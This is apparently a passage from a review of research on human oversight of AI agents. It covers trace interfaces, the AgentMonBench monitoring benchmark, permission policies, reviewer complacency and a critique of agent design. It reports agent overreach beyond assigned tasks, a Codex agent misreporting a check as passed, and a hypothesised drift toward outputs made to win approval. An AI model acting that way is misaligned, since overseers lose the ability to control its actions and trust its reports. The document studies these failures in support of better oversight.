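The third study tested an interface built around the specification. The interface listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as which breed of dog it had picked when the task didn't specify one. Each entry linked to the matching part of the full trace.

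Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from a GPT-5 agent, four using this interface and four using the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published averages.

| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
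| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with either interface, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65), but the 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so even this difference could be due to chance.

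The change in confidence is more worrying (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the plain trace, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, and that doubt might have led them to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both. This finding rests on only 11 accepted wrong answers per interface, but it matches the effect of explanations in the Theta experiment.

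The check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. Generating the marks with software could add more mistakes. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use.

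Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentGUI* that people identified key elements of traces 38% faster with their interface (p = .023). That is useful to anyone supervising several agents, but finding key elements faster does not necessarily mean catching more errors.

### Picking out the decisions that matter

Another approach is to have software choose which parts of a run a person should see. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three sets of 100 examples that tests how well language models do this for software projects.

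| Set | How the researchers made it | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted 484 conditions from documents that describe what programs should do | Important behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentions |
| SilentSwap | Made five changes to each program that its existing tests did not detect | The changes |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut real sessions with coding agents just before the user objected to something | The decision that needed the user's attention |

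In an example of the third kind, an agent's clean-up step risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to organise the record before a model reads it, called an evidence-grounded behaviour graph. For a trace, it works as follows:

1. Software splits the record into pieces of evidence, each with a label and its original wording.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity, such as a request, the agent's action and its response.
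3. It groups related activities by task and links the groups.
4. A language model reads the organised record, names the decision the user should check and cites the evidence.

The first three steps follow fixed rules and use no AI. On the real sessions, all eight models tested did better with the graph than with the raw record. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 37% to 61% of sessions with the graph, compared with 34% to 55% with the raw record.

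All of those sessions contained a decision worth checking, so Sun and colleagues measured false alarms by giving three models 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without.

| Model | Raw record: detected / false alarms | d′ | Graph: detected / false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 0.1 | 94% / 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 0.3 | 58% / 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 0.3 | 54% / 16% | 1.1 |

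The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, show a real improvement from a very low baseline. Even the best combination would be hard to use in practice. If 5 sessions in 100 contained a decision worth checking, GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag about 3 of them, along with 15 sessions that needed no attention.

Better searching would not fix this, because in every failure that Sun and colleagues examined from the real sessions, the model had the relevant events in front of it and misjudged them.

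The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex agent on five research tasks, once with reviews based on the graph and once without. Without the reviews, Codex reported in one task that a check of a live online service had passed. With them, it found that the check had reused a stored response and told the user. People checked the benchmark's labels, but the researchers did not test the method with reviewers or measure whether people make better decisions after a warning like this one. Each comparison is also a single pair of runs on a task built around a known failure.

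### Asking permission first

A person has to decide whether to allow an action that cannot be undone before the agent takes it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways to arrange this. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were required by the tasks and 7 overreached, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

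One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
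| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the group with model review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Among participants assigned at random, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved each action was similar, at 25.0 points.

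Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

People who had written rules approved more, perhaps because they felt that the limits were already in place, but the experiment did not test this explanation. All three groups reported a similar, high sense of control.

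In the group with model review, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who still approved nearly half of them. Tools like the behaviour graph might likewise help people detect a problem without leading them to stop it.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. No real money or data was at stake. But when the assistant asked participants who wrote rules about 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said it should never take, they approved 24.

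A real product would also have to recognise which rule applies. In a separate test, Yan's classifier let through 14% of the software tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites another comparison of oversight strategies for computer-using agents, in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them. If that holds generally, a clinic might gain more by denying its agent access to some functions than by improving the approval screen.

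### When people stop checking

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Many thought the time saved justified checking less. Others noticed only afterwards that they had done so, including one who found that the AI had cited a nonexistent article.

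Low stakes are a good reason to check an agent's work less. Being in a hurry is a weaker reason, because it makes checking more of a burden but doesn't make errors less harmful. An agent's good record justifies fewer checks only if the user would have noticed any earlier errors, since a user who has stopped checking will think the record is good however the agent performs.

The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a check in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results.

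| How far people got with a silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Very few people skipped checking. The biggest problem was checks that could not have found the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero.

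In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

A visible failure may briefly restore attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak at best, because only six people were in the second situation. Learning about their own misses may have helped participants more. After they saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could also explain this improvement.

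Professionals also rely on visible signs of success. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines developers who supervise software agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

### The case that agent design undermines oversight

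Mitchell and colleagues argue that these lapses largely result from how companies build agents. An agent asks for one approval after another until the user stops reading the requests. It also produces plans, tool calls and reasons faster than anyone can review them. Developers mostly judge agents by speed and completed tasks, so they have little reason to slow the agent down for the overseer.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs would weaken oversight further and make the next round of approvals even less informative.

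The studies above support the first part of this argument fairly well, since people did approve overreach and confidently accept flawed work. The loop as a whole is still a hypothesis, because Mitchell and colleagues report no experiments and the evidence they cite, such as users' preference for models that flatter them, covers only individual steps. Their claim that overseers gradually lose skill has only limited support, as discussed in the previous section.

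They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They partly accept that better tools would help, but say that no interface can make up for exhausting shifts or an unqualified reviewer.

Their remedies fall into six groups, and most lack a direct test with agents.

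| Group | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Mixed results with simpler AI advice: some benefit when judging meals, none with heart sounds |
| Choosing what needs approval | Limits on what the agent may do unasked; review of a whole batch of changes | Rules written by users blocked less overreach than approval of every action, as Yan found; the studies above did not test batch review |
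| Monitoring the reviewer | Planted errors; alerts when review times fall | People spent longer on defects they fixed, as Dissanayake and colleagues found; nobody there acted on such signals |
| Training | Regular practice without AI | No test in the agent studies above |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Older research on automated systems; no test in the agent studies above |
| Roles | A reviewer who gains nothing from approval | No test in the agent studies above |

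Participants in Yan's study rarely set limits, so its result is not evidence against limits themselves. An employer could set a few "never" rules itself, such as one that forbids the clinic's agent to change a dose.

Reviewing an agent's actions in batches suits work that people can reverse, such as edits to a file, but comes too late for a prescription that the agent has already sent. Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them also needs care. If a doctor misses a planted wrong dose in a draft, the software can withhold the draft. When an agent sends prescriptions itself, the planted error must never reach the pharmacy, so the clinic would have to run the test on simulated patients or block the action whatever the doctor decides.
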